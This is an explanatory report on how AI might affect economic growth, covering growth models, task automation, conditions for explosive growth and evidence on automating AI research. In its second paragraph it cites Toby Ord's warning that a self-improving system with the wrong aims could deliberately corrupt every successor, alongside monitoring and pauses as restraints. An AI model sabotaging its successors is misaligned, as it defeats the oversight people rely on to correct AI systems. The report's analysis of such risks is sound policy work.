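# How much of AI's effect on economic growth depends on automating research and on general autonomous systems

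## The growth models and the kinds of AI in question

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones noted in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years, with others who think world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become, but forecasters also disagree about whether fast growth needs AI that does research, AI that replaces workers throughout the economy, general systems that act on their own, or only specialised tools that people use.

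How much of AI's effect on growth depends on particular capabilities matters for policy, because some capabilities are more dangerous than others. Toby Ord of Oxford University is most concerned about AI that does research on its own successors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he warns that such systems could advance faster than safety research and public understanding, and that a single system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt every system built after it. The restrictions he considers include monitoring, monthly limits on capability gains, pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain approaches. These are all forms of partial restraint, in which a society gives up some AI capabilities and keeps using the rest. Partial restraint reduces the growth dividend, which is the difference between an economy's output with AI and its output without it. The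 reduction is large if a few dangerous capabilities supply most of the dividend, and small if ordinary tools do.

### Capital, labour and technology

Economists usually explain output by three things. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other equipment. Labour is the work people do. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain, and economists often read it as the level of technology. A standard formula, with Y for output, K for capital, L for labour and A for TFP, is

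Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6

The exponent on labour is also labour's share of income, here 60 percent. One percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent, and one percent more capital raises it by 0.4 percent. A one percent rise in A raises output by one percent with the same amount of capital and labour.

Capital cannot keep growth going by itself in this formula, because each additional machine adds less output than the one before if the number of workers stays the same. But capital amplifies improvements in technology. When A rises, incomes rise, people invest part of the extra income, and the capital stock grows until its ratio to output returns to its earlier level. By then, a one percent rise in A has raised output per person by about 1.7 percent (1 divided by 0.6).

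Jones attributes the 2 percent annual growth in US output per person since 1950 to better education (roughly 0.5 percentage points), a larger share of the population in work (0.2 points), and TFP (1.3 points). His TFP figure includes the effect of the additional capital that better technology brings with it. It also includes about 0.3 points from better use of talent and other resources, such as the entry of women and Black Americans into occupations that had excluded them, so not all TFP growth comes from better technology.

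In this account, AI can add to the effective supply of labour by doing people's work, and it can make A grow faster by helping with discovery.

### How research raises technology

Ideas differ from most goods in that any number of people can use the same one at once. A million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and the stock of ideas depends on how much research people do. Growth economists describe the link with an idea production function:

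dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount by which technology rises in a short period. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. When it is below one, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles the number of ideas they produce. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could raise technology by the same percentage every year forever.

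Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = R^λ / A^β

Research effort pushes this rate up, and technology already achieved pulls it down. For the rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_R, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting λ · g_R equal to β · g_A gives

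g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent. The economy returns to the steady rate of technology growth, r · g_R, after departing from it. If technology grows faster than this for a while, A^β grows faster than R^λ, which slows growth again. If technology grows more slowly, growth speeds up.

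This is the core of semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones introduced in 1995. It implies that a constant research effort gives ever slower percentage growth, and that lasting growth needs ever more research. If r is 0.32, research effort has to rise by about 3 percent a year for technology to rise by 1 percent. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates a similar value, about one third, for the US economy as a whole. Research employment in the mainly rich countries of the OECD grew at around that 3 percent pace, but Jones finds that its growth slowed from 4.1 percent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.8 percent afterwards. If the slowdown were permanent, the theory implies that long-run growth would fall by the same proportion.

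For output per person to grow by 20 percent a year through research alone, technology would have to grow by about 12 percent a year and research effort by more than 37 percent, doubling about every two years. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long, but computing power might. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate that the stock of computing power in Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Whether this computing power counts as research effort depends on how much of a researcher's work the chips can do.

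### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose an AI tool permanently doubles what every researcher gets done, replaces no researchers, and does not improve further. Research effort R is then twice what it would otherwise have been, but it grows at the same rate as before.

In the long run technology must again grow at its old rate, r · g_R. For R^λ / A^β to return to its old value, A must rise enough to offset the doubling of R, so technology ends up higher by a factor of 2^r. With r at 0.32, technology is permanently about 25 percent higher than it would have been. Investment then adds to the gain. If labour's share is 0.6, output per person ends up higher by a factor of 1.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.45.

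The adjustment takes decades. Suppose that technology was growing by 1 percent a year before the tool arrived and that there is no duplication (λ = 1). The tool immediately raises that rate to 2 percent. By Jones's formula for such transitions, half of the extra growth is gone after about 13 years. Technology is about 8 percent above its old path after ten years, 15 percent after 25 years and 20 percent after 50. How quickly the extra growth fades depends heavily on β. If ideas in the whole economy became harder to find as slowly as they have in computer chips, where β is about 0.2, the halving would take two centuries.

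The tool in this example has a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The difference matters for AI because many inventions, even very good ones, have only level effects in these models. A tool that doubles research output once does not make growth permanently faster, but a series of tools that doubled it again every ten years would add about 2.2 percentage points to technology's annual growth rate for as long as the series continued.

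Level effects can still be large. An increase of 45 percent equals almost 19 years of growth at 2 percent. Jones calculates that more than 80 percent of US growth in recent decades came from changes that can have only level effects in the long run, such as longer schooling and a rising share of the population in research. These changes cannot continue forever, because schooling cannot exceed a lifetime and the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent. On his figures, population growth alone would give long-run growth of only about 0.3 percent a year. A series of level effects can therefore sustain a country's growth for generations, and a restriction that prevented a large one would greatly reduce income even if the long-run growth rate did not change.

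Comparing studies requires some care over units. Jones also calculates that if the number of researchers in the world tripled, as talented people in China, India and elsewhere got the chance to do research, income per person would end up 1.44 times as high. A tripling in the example above would make it about 1.8 times as high. The two calculations use almost the same number for the returns to research, but Jones applies his to a measure of technology that already includes the response of capital.

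### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

The formula for output treats labour as a single quantity, which is too coarse for AI because a system may write good code but be unable to install a boiler. In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, each performed by either people or machines. Automation means machines take over tasks that people used to do, and the automation share, f, is the fraction of tasks in a sector that AI performs. Economists apply the same model to research, where the tasks might include reading papers, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to study next.

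AI's productivity depends only partly on the share of tasks it can automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Increasing efficiency is like adding more artificial researchers who can still do only the same kinds of work.

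How much the automated tasks add to output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use more of one task in place of another. When it is below one, every task is essential, and abundance in one cannot make up for scarcity in another.

In a hypothetical economy, two tasks, design and installation, are equally important. The economy starts with one unit of each and one unit of output. AI then multiplies the amount of design by 100, while the amount of installation does not change.

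| Elasticity of substitution | Output after design rises 100-fold | Highest output possible with unlimited design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | about 30 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in half of the economy's tasks does not quite double output, and further improvement in design then adds almost nothing. Installation has become the weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. It also takes up almost all spending, because its price rises as design gets cheaper. Jones summarizes this mechanism by saying that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

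But people can move between tasks. If machines take over design completely and the designers retrain as installers, the amount of installation doubles, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling on output rises from 2 to 4. Trammell and Korinek show that the same happens with many tasks, because each time the share of tasks that only people can do halves, the workforce can put twice as much labour into each remaining task. If machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and capital were plentiful, output would grow at a steady exponential rate without exploding.

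The historical record is a reason to take the low elasticities seriously. In the simplest task-based model, which the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998, the elasticity is one, and long-run growth equals the growth rate of A divided by one minus the share of automated tasks. Raising that share from one third to two thirds would double the growth rate. Farms, factories and offices automated extensively in the twentieth century, yet US growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for most of the century. Jones describes two ways to reconcile the model with this record. Either people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, or the elasticity is below one, so the weight of the automated sectors shrinks as they become more productive. New tasks protect people's role only while people can do them and machines cannot, whereas with an elasticity below one,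 even a single essential task that remains with people is a weak link.

### What explosive growth means

In mathematics, growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising. A simple equation separates the cases:

dA/dt = k · A^p

If the exponent p is one, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If p is below one, the growth rate falls over time. If p is above one, the growth rate rises without limit and A becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. For example, with p at 1.5 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, the growth rate reaches 4 percent after 50 years and 20 percent after 90, and A becomes infinite at year 100.

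The idea production function can turn into this equation when machines do the research, because better technology makes the economy richer and a richer economy can afford more machines. If machines do all the research and their number rises in proportion to A, so does research effort, and the exponent on A in the production function rises from 1−β to 1−β+λ. The new exponent exceeds one exactly when λ is larger than β, which means that r is larger than one. Automated research does not lead to an explosion by this route if ideas get harder to find faster than the extra machines can find them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this point against the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. They reserve "intelligence explosion"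 for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition in which AI progress speeds up with no increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

Growth can also accelerate forever without a singularity. Under Ord's example, dA/dt = A · log(A), the growth rate grows exponentially but A is finite at every date. He argues that a true singularity is harder to reach than recent models imply, because the time one generation of AI needs to produce the next would have to shrink towards zero. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. People who use the equations mean that the equations could describe events well for a time, until growth meets some physical or practical limit.

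In ordinary use, "explosive" refers to the size of the growth rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, starts from AI that would make world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. In an introduction to the same work, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson points out that output would double every two or three years at 30 percent growth, whereas doubling has taken 20 to 30 years since 1900. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, one participant calculates that ten years of growth at 20 percent would bring about 90 years of progress at the twentieth-century rate.

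Growth can be explosive in one sense and not the other. An economy that grew by a constant 25 percent a year would be explosive only in the ordinary sense, because its growth rate would not be rising. One whose growth rose from 2 percent to 3 percent over a century, and kept rising, would be explosive only in the mathematical sense. This report uses "explosive growth" to mean growth whose rate keeps rising, and gives a figure, such as 20 percent a year, where the size of the rate matters.

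### Use, generality and autonomy

Debates about AI and growth often conflate three properties of AI systems. The first is whether people use the AI for research, which advances technology, or for production, which makes goods and services with existing technology. The second is how general the system is, from narrow AI that handles one kind of task to a general system that can handle most kinds. The third is how autonomously it acts. Tool AI assists people, who still make the decisions and initiate the work, while an autonomous agent carries out whole jobs without a person directing each step. None of these properties determines the others.

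| | In research | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | A program that predicts the shapes of proteins for a biologist | Software that suggests replies to a customer-service worker |
| Narrow and autonomous | A system that runs experiments on AI training by itself and keeps the changes that work | A driverless taxi |
| General tool | A chatbot that helps scientists in any field with reading, code and analysis | A chatbot that drafts letters, contracts and budgets for office staff |
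| General and autonomous | An artificial researcher that chooses problems and pursues them in any field | An artificial employee that can take over most jobs |

The protein program is the best-known case of a narrow tool with large scientific value. Trammell and Korinek use it to show that AI already speeds up research, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing it. Researchers still decide which proteins to study and what to do with the results. The system that runs its own training experiments is harder to classify as narrow or general. Its subject is narrow, but it may need many of the abilities of a general system to take over all of AI research.

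Generality also affects how far progress in AI spreads through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help optimise AI systems from the broader ones that most economic work requires. AI could improve very quickly at AI research while its value to a hospital or a building firm rose slowly. An explosion limited to the first kind of capability would therefore have little effect on growth in the wider economy.

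The models above have no separate term for autonomy. They include the automation share, the elasticity of substitution and the returns to research, and a task counts as automated if a machine performs it, whether a person or another machine assigned it. An electronic calculator, for example, automates arithmetic without being an agent. Autonomy enters the models indirectly, because directing and checking machines is also a task. If people must do that task and the elasticity is below one, human direction can become the weak link, like installation in the two-task example. How much this would limit growth depends on how many machines one person can direct and whether people can check results faster than machines produce them.

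These distinctions separate five positions on where the growth would come from. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that explosive growth could come from automating research, above all research on AI itself. Trammell and Korinek find the case for much faster growth more robust when machines replace ordinary labour in production, whether or not they also do research. Economists who stress weak links expect modest gains until machines can do almost everything. Cunningham replies, in the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, that this is a claim about how long full automation will take, and that growth would be extraordinary once it arrived. Advocates of tool AI hold that systems under human direction could deliver most of the benefits. The opposing view is that most of the economic gain depends on autonomy. The American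 research organisation RAND provides numbers for this view by comparing a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World" of fully autonomous AI that can replace workers completely. The two worlds also differ in the range of work AI can do, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of autonomy alone.

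## The view that automating research is what makes growth explode

The idea that machines able to do research would set off runaway progress goes back to I. J. Good's essay on ultraintelligent machines. He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reproduced on organism.earth). Designing machines is one of these activities, so each machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

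Good did not ask how much harder each improvement would be than the last, or how smarter machines would lead to more food, housing and medicine. He also imagined a machine that outdoes people at every kind of thinking, while real machines take over one task at a time. Growth economists have since filled in these parts of the argument. In their models, whether growth explodes depends on the share of tasks that are automated and the returns to research.

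### When machines do the research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the task-based model to research. Machines already do some research tasks, such as sequencing genomes and solving equations, and people do the rest. The effect of further automation depends on whether it happens once or continues, and on the elasticity of substitution between the tasks.

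If machines take over some research tasks only once and the elasticity is below one, the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate does not, because the people doing the remaining tasks soon limit total research effort. At an elasticity of exactly one, the same step raises the growth rate permanently. Continuing automation raises the growth rate even when the elasticity is low. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer tasks, and by the formula of Aghion and colleagues, effective research effort grows by 4 percent a year even if nobody joins the profession. With returns to research of 0.32, technology grows about 1.3 percentage points a year faster. That would roughly double its recent pace in the United States, but the growth rate would then stay constant.

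An explosion becomes possible once machines do all the research. In the simplest version, people use technology to produce output (Y = A · L), the economy turns a fraction s of that output into new machines K, and the machines produce all new ideas. If there is no duplicated work and machines do not wear out, technology and the number of machines grow at these rates:

g_A = (K/A) · A^(1−β)

g_K = s · L · (A/K)

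Multiplying the two rates shows whether the loop between machines and technology gains speed, because the ratio of one to the other cancels out:

g_A · g_K = s · L · A^(1−β)

If β is below one, the right side increases as technology advances, so the two growth rates cannot both settle at constant values. They rise together, and output becomes infinite in finite time. If β is above one, the right side shrinks and growth slows.

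Automating production has a weaker effect in the same framework. If machines do all the work of making goods while technology improves at a constant rate, growth speeds up forever but stays finite at every date.

For automated research to cause an explosion, returns to research (here 1/β) must therefore again be above one. The estimate for the whole US economy is about one third, so on this evidence even fully automating science would not cause an explosion by itself. How far AI could improve these returns depends largely on why ideas get harder to find. One reason may be that scientists must learn more and more to reach the frontier of their field. Aghion and colleagues think AI could escape this burden, since it can absorb far more of what people already know. But if the easy discoveries are running out, they write, AI might be better at finding those that remain but would not change what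 there is to discover.

Growth can also explode without complete automation if the elasticity is one. Let f be the share of research tasks that machines perform and a the share of production tasks. The condition is then

f · r / (1 − a) > 1

The condition includes production because investment amplifies each new idea more strongly when machines do more of the production. If machines did half the tasks in both research and production and r were 2, the left side would equal 2 and growth would explode. With figures closer to the actual economy, where capital's share is 0.4 and r is 0.32, the left side is only 0.53 even when machines do all the research. (Philip Trammell later found an error in the last step of the published proof and supplied a correct proof, and Jones then marked the step as wrong.)

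Aghion and colleagues also object that automating research could weaken firms' incentive to fund it. In another of their models, each innovation requires one step that machines can do and a second that needs human researchers. Firms pay for the human step because they expect to profit until a rival's innovation displaces theirs. The faster machines complete the first step, the sooner that happens. In the extreme case, the expected profit falls to zero, firms stop paying researchers, and growth tapers off. This could slow research that is only partly automated, although governments could fund the human step. The problem disappears if machines do both steps.

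The example closest to Good's argument separates thinking from physical work. An AI improves its own thinking, and its intelligence explodes if each improvement makes the next one easy enough. Aghion and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential to output, so even unlimited intelligence would add only modestly to production directly. It could still cause an economic explosion through research, by discovering ways to make physical work more productive, provided natural laws do not cap that productivity.

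### Two feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from one kind of research to a network of sectors. Their model has one sector that produces goods and services and three research sectors, for AI software, computer chips, and everything else. AI can perform some share of the tasks in each sector.

The first of their two feedback loops is technological. Better software gets more work out of each chip, and better chips provide more computing power for the same money. Both increase the supply of artificial workers, who speed up research in every sector, including research on software and chips. The second loop is economic. Higher output pays for more chips, which run more artificial workers, who raise output again through production and research.

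Feedback of this kind already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Higher output has also always paid for more machines. But as long as machines only assist people, the limited number of people weakens each feedback loop. A better design tool doesn't increase the number of designers, and with the production formula used earlier, doubling the capital stock without adding workers raises output by only 32 percent.

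This changes when machines replace people, because the economy can then use its output to make more labour. Twice as many machines and twice as many workers produce twice as much, so investment no longer runs into diminishing returns in the tasks that AI has taken over. Davidson argued in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that labour, capital and technology could all accumulate over most of the last 10,000 years, because more output supported more people and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. The link between output and population broke when richer societies began to have fewer children. Artificial workers would restore it, because a richer economy could again add workers.

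### The condition for an explosion

In words, growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. With the numbers that Davidson and colleagues use, the condition is

f_Y + 1 · f_S + 5 · f_H + 0.53 · f_A > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs: f_Y in production, f_S in software research, f_H in chip research (H for hardware) and f_A in general research. The number in front of each share gives the strength of the feedback through that sector. One can see where these numbers come from by adding one percent to the supply of artificial labour and following it through the economy:

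- In production, the addition raises output by f_Y percent once other capital has caught up, and the economy buys that many more chips.
- In software research, it raises research effort by f_S percent. The returns to research are 1, so software improves by f_S percent.
- In chip research, where the returns are 5, chips improve by 5 · f_H percent.
- In general research, where the returns are 0.32, technology improves by 0.32 · f_A percent. Investment amplifies this to 0.53 · f_A percent more output, which again buys chips.

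The supply of artificial labour depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software, so the four effects add up. If a one percent increase in artificial labour leads to a further increase of more than one percent, each increase is larger than the last, and growth accelerates without limit. If production and general research are the only sectors, this condition is the same as the 2019 condition.

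Davidson and colleagues base the returns to research on estimates of past progress. Returns of 5 mean that each doubling of chip research eventually doubles chip performance five times, a 32-fold gain. This is extraordinarily high, but it matches the industry's history. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is about four doublings of investment and twenty of computing power.

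The condition gives a separate threshold for each combination of sectors:

| Where AI performs tasks | Left side of the condition | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 · f | 13 percent |
| Software and chip research | 6 · f | 17 percent |
| Chip research only | 5 · f | 20 percent |
| Software research only | 1 · f | 100 percent (borderline) |
| Production only | 1 · f | 100 percent (borderline) |
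| General research only | 0.53 · f | no share is enough |

Automating chip research has by far the largest effect in these results. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the effect of automating a chip research task at about ten times that of automating a production task. The coefficients above imply that it is five times that of automating a production task and a little under ten times that of automating general research. On either figure, a modest amount of automation in one small industry would have a larger effect than the complete automation of all other science.

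*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, opened by quoting a prediction that AI able to automate AI research would be "enough to kick off intense feedback loops". If AI research means software alone, fully automating it falls just short of causing explosive growth in this model. With these coefficients, the left side would equal exactly one, and software would improve by the same percentage each year on a fixed stock of chips. Any additional automation in another sector would make growth explosive. Growth could also explode with no automation of software research, if AI did somewhat more than a fifth of chip research.

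The loops also amplify growth below the threshold. If the left side is 0.5, one percent more artificial labour leads to another half percent, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two percent. At 0.9 the total is ten percent. The effects of automation therefore rise steeply near the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the economy's steady growth rate, and that automating another five percentage points of tasks would be enough for growth to have no steady rate.

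### How soon an explosion would come

The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but not when. Davidson and colleagues say that output might take many decades to diverge close to the threshold. They therefore simulated the model with numbers based on recent trends in AI.

If AI performs 15 percent of tasks in every sector, the simulated economy reaches a singularity after about 16 years. At 20 percent, it takes about nine years. If AI performs all software research and 5 percent of tasks in the other sectors, it takes about six years.

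Of these cases, full software automation with 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to an explosion soonest, even though its loops are weaker in the long run than those from 20 percent automation everywhere. It brings the left side of the condition to 1.33, against 1.51. The explosion probably arrives sooner because software already improves so quickly. The column cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and full automation would immediately multiply the effort behind that progress. Software research thus affects the date of an explosion more than one would expect from its coefficient in the condition.

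The most important assumption behind these dates is that there are no bottlenecks. The baseline model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, so abundant artificial labour in 13 percent of tasks can make up for scarcity in the other 87 percent. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth still explodes if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13 percent threshold is therefore a poor guide to how close the present economy is to an explosion. At an elasticity of one, a task's weight also equals its share of labour costs, so the threshold refers to work that earns 13 percent of the wages in each sector. AI that assists with a much larger share of jobs may still be far below that threshold.

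The model also assumes that a single stock of AI software serves every sector, so an improvement made while automating software research raises the productivity of artificial workers in hospitals, chip factories and law firms by the same amount. If progress in AI research carried over only partly to other work, software could still improve itself, but it would do less to improve chips and raise output, and an economic explosion would come later.

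Another simplification is that each use of computing power, such as research or production, receives a fixed share of the total. In practice, companies could move chips into research when that is most profitable, which would speed up the technological loop, or into serving customers, which would slow it. The simulations also assume high rates of investment. The investment rate affects the dates but not whether the condition holds, because the economic loop works only as fast as people turn output into new chips. The stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. Spending on chips cannot outpace the rest of the economy like this for long unless AI raises output enough to pay for it.

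Another objection is that models of this type treat a better AI as a larger number of identical researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out an odd implication, which is that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If a few hard tasks require abilities that no number of weaker researchers can replace, growth in artificial labour overstates growth in research. More efficient software would then help less than these models imply, and the ability to perform new tasks would matter more.

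### The case from the laboratories

People in AI companies often claim more than the model supports: they expect AI research to be automated first and to lead to the automation of everything else. Davidson and colleagues (2025) quote a prediction that robotics and the use of AI in medicine and law might take longer, but that millions of automated AI researchers would remove the remaining obstacles. Software research would then raise the automation shares in the other sectors, and it would matter less whether software alone is enough.

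Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A month later he told Axios that the coming acceleration was especially promising for science and medicine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Anthropic has also written about "compute multipliers", improvements that let it do more with its computing power. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog in November, the company applies Good's argument to its own product, expecting Claude to discover these multipliers by itself so that their number can "grow faster and faster".

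Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, provides the most detailed evidence. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May, up from a few percent before February 2025, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

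Two experiments measured research more directly. In the first, Claude had to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The best Claude model in May 2025 made the code about three times as fast, and a newer one in April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In the second experiment, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale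 models.

Choosing what to work on was the largest remaining gap in June. Anthropic argues that this gap may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely from a new idea. Claude's judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done next. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Because the researcher's choice had room for improvement in all of these cases, the results are evidence of progress between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers overall.

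This is strong evidence that AI was taking over a growing share of software research, at least in one company, but much weaker evidence for explosive growth. A one-time fourfold rise in what each researcher produces would have only a level effect on software. Anthropic claims that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even without good research judgement, but that requires each improvement in Claude to bring a further gain of similar size, which depends on the returns to software research. The evidence also gives no information about f_H, the share with by far the largest coefficient.

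Davidson works at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. One of his three co-authors, Anton Korinek, has since joined Anthropic's research group, the Anthropic Institute. The authors disclose this and state that Korinek did the research for the paper at the University of Virginia.

### From software to chips and factories

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or help to produce more chips. The loops differ mainly in speed. A company can copy new software onto existing computers almost at once, but better chip designs require new production runs, and more chips require new factories, equipment and power. Davidson and colleagues model these loops through software research, chip research and the extra output that pays for more chips.

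Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the case for the software loop on its own. It argues that soon after AI systems can handle the whole process of AI research, from choosing questions to training new models, companies could run many times more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately be faster than today. Progress would then keep accelerating if software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. Forethought finds that in the past it probably has, which implies returns above one. The later model's estimate of exactly one is more cautious, and a small difference either way changes whether software can explode by itself.

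Forethought considers two obstacles that would slow progress. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training a new model can take months. But better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, and if they continue to do so, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last. Forethought concludes that the first fully automated systems might produce far more capable successors within months, without any new chips.

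80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people do research on the most advanced AI, while existing data centres could do the work of millions of engineers if AI reached their level. In March 2025 Davidson estimated that automation would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one. Each year, companies have been able to run more than three times as many copies of a model on the same chips. At that rate, three years' progress would turn 10 million artificial workers into about 270 million, compared with about 10 million human scientists in the world. If the artificial workers became as productive as those scientists, a century of technological progress might take less than ten years, according to a Forethought estimate cited by 80,000 Hours.

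Artificial researchers on this scale would not by themselves produce a century's worth of goods, because people still have to test many ideas, build new equipment and put it to use. Aghion and colleagues found the same gap between thinking and physical work in Good's argument. Davidson and colleagues close it partly through the economic loop, in which AI earns money that buys more chips. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. Twice as much computing power can run twice as many artificial workers and also train better ones, so revenue could more than double. The guide reports that leading companies had been multiplying their computing power by three to four each year and their revenue by four to five. These figures are consistent with the loop, though revenue also grows when more people try a new product.

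Even so, 80,000 Hours expects an explosion limited to chips and software to end. Once a hundred artificial experts can help with every small decision, another chip would earn less than it costs. Further growth would then depend on robots that can build factories, power plants and more robots. Many economists in the debate expect this cycle of robots building robots, together with chip production, to cause most of the acceleration over 5 to 20 years, and self-improving software to cause only a small part.

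## The view that replacing ordinary labour matters more than automating research

Several economists think that automating ordinary labour matters more for growth than automating research. They argue that an economy able to build its own workers would escape the diminishing returns that limit investment today. This would not require AI to do any research, only machines that can do the work of mines, factories, warehouses and offices, using technology that people already have or keep improving at their usual pace. Some of these economists also argue that research has contributed less to past growth than people in AI companies assume.

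### Workers that an economy can build

Investment alone cannot sustain growth today, as the production formula used earlier implies. Suppose an economy has $100 of machines, which produce $50 of output a year with a fixed number of workers. It invests 56 percent of its output, and a tenth of its machines wear out each year, so in the first year it adds $28 of machines and loses $10. By that formula, without technological progress, growth stops once output has roughly doubled, because replacing worn-out machines then uses up all investment.

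Now suppose that machines do all the work, so that output rises in proportion to their number. After one year the economy has machines worth $118, which produce $59. A year later it has machines worth $139, which produce almost $70. Output grows by 18 percent every year, even though nobody has invented anything. The growth rate is

g = s · q − δ

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, q is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and δ (delta) is the share of machines that wears out. In the condition for an explosion that Davidson and colleagues use, fully automating production only reaches the borderline. But an economy on the borderline can grow at a steady rate, and nothing in the condition prevents that rate from being very high.

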